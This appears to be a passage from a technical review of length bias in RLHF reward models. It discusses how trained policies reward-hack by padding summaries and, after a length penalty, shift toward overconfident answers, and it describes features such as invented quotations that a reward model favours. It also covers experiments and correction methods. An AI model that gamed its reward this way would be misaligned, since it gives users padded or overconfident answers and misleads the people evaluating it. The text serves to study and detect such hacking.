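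An easy way to look for such habits before any reinforcement learning is to sample many summaries of each post from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries chosen this way were about as good as those of a trained policy with the same average reward. If the chosen summaries are longer than the rest, reading them will show what the extra words are for. But choosing the best of 64 summaries corresponds to a divergence of only 3.2, so this method can miss habits that appear under stronger optimisation.

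Showing reward hacking requires evidence from the trained policy. Raters could list the facts in its summaries and in the supervised model's summaries of the same posts. If the token count has risen but the number of correct, relevant facts has not, the policy has learned to pad. A researcher could then cut the padding from the policy's summaries and ask other raters to compare the two versions without knowing which is which. If these raters find the shorter version at least as good, but the reward model scores it lower after allowing for the effect of editing, the reward model has rewarded padding that didn't improve the summary.

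Under Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, this would count as hacking only if people also rated the policy's summaries below the supervised model's overall. OpenAI's over-optimised policies meet that condition, but its main policies clearly don't. A policy that pads may also have learned to do so for a reason other than length bias, such as a reward for politeness. The most direct test is to remove the length bias from the reward model, train a second policy from the same starting point, and see whether the padding goes away.

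## What happens when the length bias is removed

Length bias can make a policy pad its texts, but correcting the reward model can introduce other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on chat answers, the answers got shorter, but the policy also got more trivia questions wrong and expressed more confidence in its answers. They call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias pushes the policy towards other features that the reward model favours, such as a confident tone, flattery or a particular style.

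### A length penalty and its side effects

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B from Fein and colleagues' audit. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each setting. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of open questions. For TriviaQA, each policy also gave the probability that its answer was right.

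| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes described below. The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17% and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. The 95% interval for that accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%, but lies below the interval for the policies trained without a penalty. Stated confidence also became less accurate at predicting which answers were right. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, showed no clear change.

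The researchers infer that the policy came to rely on confidence instead of length. Earlier studies found that reward models tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones. Hedging also adds words, so a length penalty further discourages it. In a summary of the wedding post, changing "is afraid she might cry" to "will cry" would shorten the summary by several tokens and turn a worry into a prediction.

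This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policies declined to answer more often. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the 19 added points came from a fall in accuracy. A strong penalty might damage a policy's recall for reasons unrelated to confidence. Penalising a harmless feature just as strongly would help to test this.

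The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their length before RLHF, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only with the stronger penalty, which made answers much shorter than they were before RLHF. With four runs per setting, though, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller harm from the weaker penalty.

### Why a test on fixed texts can miss the problem

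Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of texts, such as a benchmark, but features that are unrelated in those texts may be correlated in the texts the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the fixed texts alone can guarantee that a correction will improve the policy, even if the score uses the true quality of every text.

The proof uses a simple example in which length, confidence and quality each have mean zero and standard deviation one, and the reward is their sum. The correction removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the fixed texts, so the correction looks ideal.

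In the supervised model's own texts, however, length has a correlation of $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality. As in the earlier formula for the shift in length, the optimal policy changes the average of any feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_c}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}.$$

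The table shows four supervised models, with $\beta=1$ for simplicity.

| Outcome of the correction | $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and fixed texts, so any test on those texts, including a phrase-substitution test, gives the same result for every row. However, the correction improves the policy in two rows and harms it in the other two.

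The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. The definition of substitution is also broader than its name suggests, because it counts any change in another irrelevant feature. Confidence falls in the table's example of substitution. If $\rho_c$ were −0.5, confidence would rise because the correction removed the old reward for length, which had lowered confidence by favouring long, hedged texts. The reward for confidence itself would not have increased.

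Lamparth and colleagues also prove that one can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring quality and the other irrelevant features in texts from policies trained with and without the correction. The proof follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to know which features to measure and how to measure true quality.

If the fixed texts come from the supervised model itself, a researcher can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimal policy would write. But with $\beta=0.05$, a summary that scores 0.5 higher than another summary of the same post gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a handful of summaries would dominate the estimate.

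Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the scale of the reward. If a correction halves every difference in reward, all the rankings stay the same, but the optimal policy changes as if the KL coefficient $\beta$ had doubled. The corrected policy might then show less reward hacking only because it stayed closer to the supervised model. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from that model would make this easier to detect.

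### Results in favour of correction

Several corrections have produced better policies by their developers' own measures. An early one, *ODIN* (2024), gives the reward model two output layers, trains one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discards the first before reinforcement learning. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. *ODIN* did not measure other biases in the trained policies. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the method on WebGPT, where its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. The policies were compared after equal amounts of training rather than at equal length, which may explain some of the difference from *ODIN*'s result.

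Post-hoc calibration doesn't require retraining the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve of average reward against length and subtract it from each score. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained with DPO on preferences from the calibrated rewards had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained with uncalibrated rewards. The researchers tested these policies on eight other benchmarks, but did not measure whether confidence, flattery or other biases had increased.

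Lamparth and colleagues tested the same calibration on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers to a request. When the answers to all requests were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, which are the only ones compared when choosing the best, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five models, the correlation within requests changed from positive to negative.

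The curve of score against length can mislead because it mixes differences between requests with differences between answers to the same request. Suppose requests for detailed explanations get long answers and high scores, but length does not affect the score among answers to any one request. The curve still rises with length, so subtracting it penalises the longer answers to every request.

Calibration made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others, with length-adjusted win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On mathematics questions, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. One language model wrote all the answers, so these results reflect a fault in how the calibration groups texts rather than a change in what a policy writes. The researchers did not measure other biases in the chosen answers, so the losses could come from substitution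 or overcorrection.

Response-conditioned training keeps length as a useful signal when the user asks for a particular length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first showed that ordinary reward models often ignored the user's request. Replacing it with an unrelated one hardly changed the models' accuracy, and they still preferred the same answer in at least 85% of pairs. Longer answers were the preferred ones in about 60% of the pairs, so favouring length could explain much of this accuracy, though fluency could also contribute.

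Cai and colleagues add length instructions to existing requests and train the reward model to separate the content a user wants from the length the user asks for. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy trained against this reward model was better than one trained against an ordinary reward model. Cai and colleagues tested their reward model for a formatting bias, but did not check whether the trained policy had acquired one.

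Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none that reported enough to show whether the method had removed a bias or replaced it with another. None measured confidence in the trained policy's texts. Twelve reported better policies, and the missing measurements aren't evidence that those policies acquired new biases.

Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. With $\beta=0.05$, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones about 56% of the time without the penalty and about 45% with it. Park and colleagues described this drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each figure comes from a single training run. GPT-4 may favour longer summaries, and the penalty may also have removed useful content.

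### When longer answers are better

Bu and colleagues argue that a correction should depend on the request. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a difficult subject may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a short one. Like ODIN, their reward model scores quality and length separately, but unlike ODIN, it keeps the length score. A third output layer sets the weight of that score based on the request.

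They compared this adaptive correction with ODIN and with training data balanced by length. GPT-4o judged each trained policy against one trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Policy's length (tokens) | Policy's wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
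| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Both blanket corrections lowered accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues conclude that the corrections removed useful length. But they sorted the pairs by which answer people chose, not by what the request needed. Any reward model that stops favouring length will tend to make more errors on pairs where people chose the longer answer. Its overall accuracy may also fall if the labellers favoured length for its own sake.

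The trained policies provide better evidence. The policy trained on balanced data wrote answers of 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the supervised model, and lost far more often than it won. The adaptive policy wrote shorter answers than the ordinary one and still won more often. However, GPT-4o may favour longer answers, and Bu and colleagues did not measure other biases in the policies.

Similarly, a summary needs more words to cover a post with several important points. The four invented summaries of the beach post earn one point per fact, and the best straight line through their rewards rises by 0.235 points per word. A blanket correction would subtract that amount for every word.

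| Words | Facts | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.12 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | −0.06 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.47 |

After the correction, a reward model that was unbiased now penalises length. Any fact that takes five or more words to state lowers the score, so a policy could learn to leave out that the date is with a girl from a festival. A phrase-substitution test would reveal this penalty, since replacing "because" with "due to the fact that" would lower the reward by 0.94. Using phrase swaps to set the size of a correction is therefore safer than trying to remove the whole length correlation.

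An adaptive correction can still reward padding. If the reward model gives length a positive weight for a complicated post, a summary scores higher for using "due to the fact that" instead of "because", as well as for including extra facts. Such a model could agree with labellers more often than a fully corrected one and still fail the phrase-substitution test.

### Passing the test after a correction

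Suppose a developer uses phrase swaps to measure a length bias of 0.025 per token, then subtracts that amount from the reward for each token. If the corrected reward model shows no length bias on new phrase families, this is good evidence that it no longer rewards wordy phrasing.

The policy could still change in other ways. Suppose that, among the supervised model's summaries of one post, confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length, and that length has a standard deviation of 6 tokens. With $\beta=0.05$, the idealised formula predicts that the correction will raise average confidence by

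$$\frac{0.025\times 0.3\times 6}{0.05}=0.9$$

standard deviations. If the correlation were +0.3, confidence would fall by the same amount. The phrase-substitution test gives the same result in both cases.

Other faults in the reward model may also remain. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, audited the Skywork model used in the length-penalty experiment. They rewrote answers without changing their length and found 10 features, out of 17, that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces, an invented quotation and made-up supporting details. A policy could exploit any of these without adding words.

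To detect such changes, the earlier comparison of policies trained with and without the correction has to measure more than padding. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different supervised models and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and quality. For summaries, raters should also count missing facts, invented facts and claims stated with more certainty than in the post. If the corrected policy is worse, training others with a quarter or half of the correction would help show whether the full correction was too strong.

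A corrected reward model may pass the phrase-substitution test and still produce a policy that hacks the reward. Even comparing trained policies can rule out only the kinds of hacking the researcher measured.
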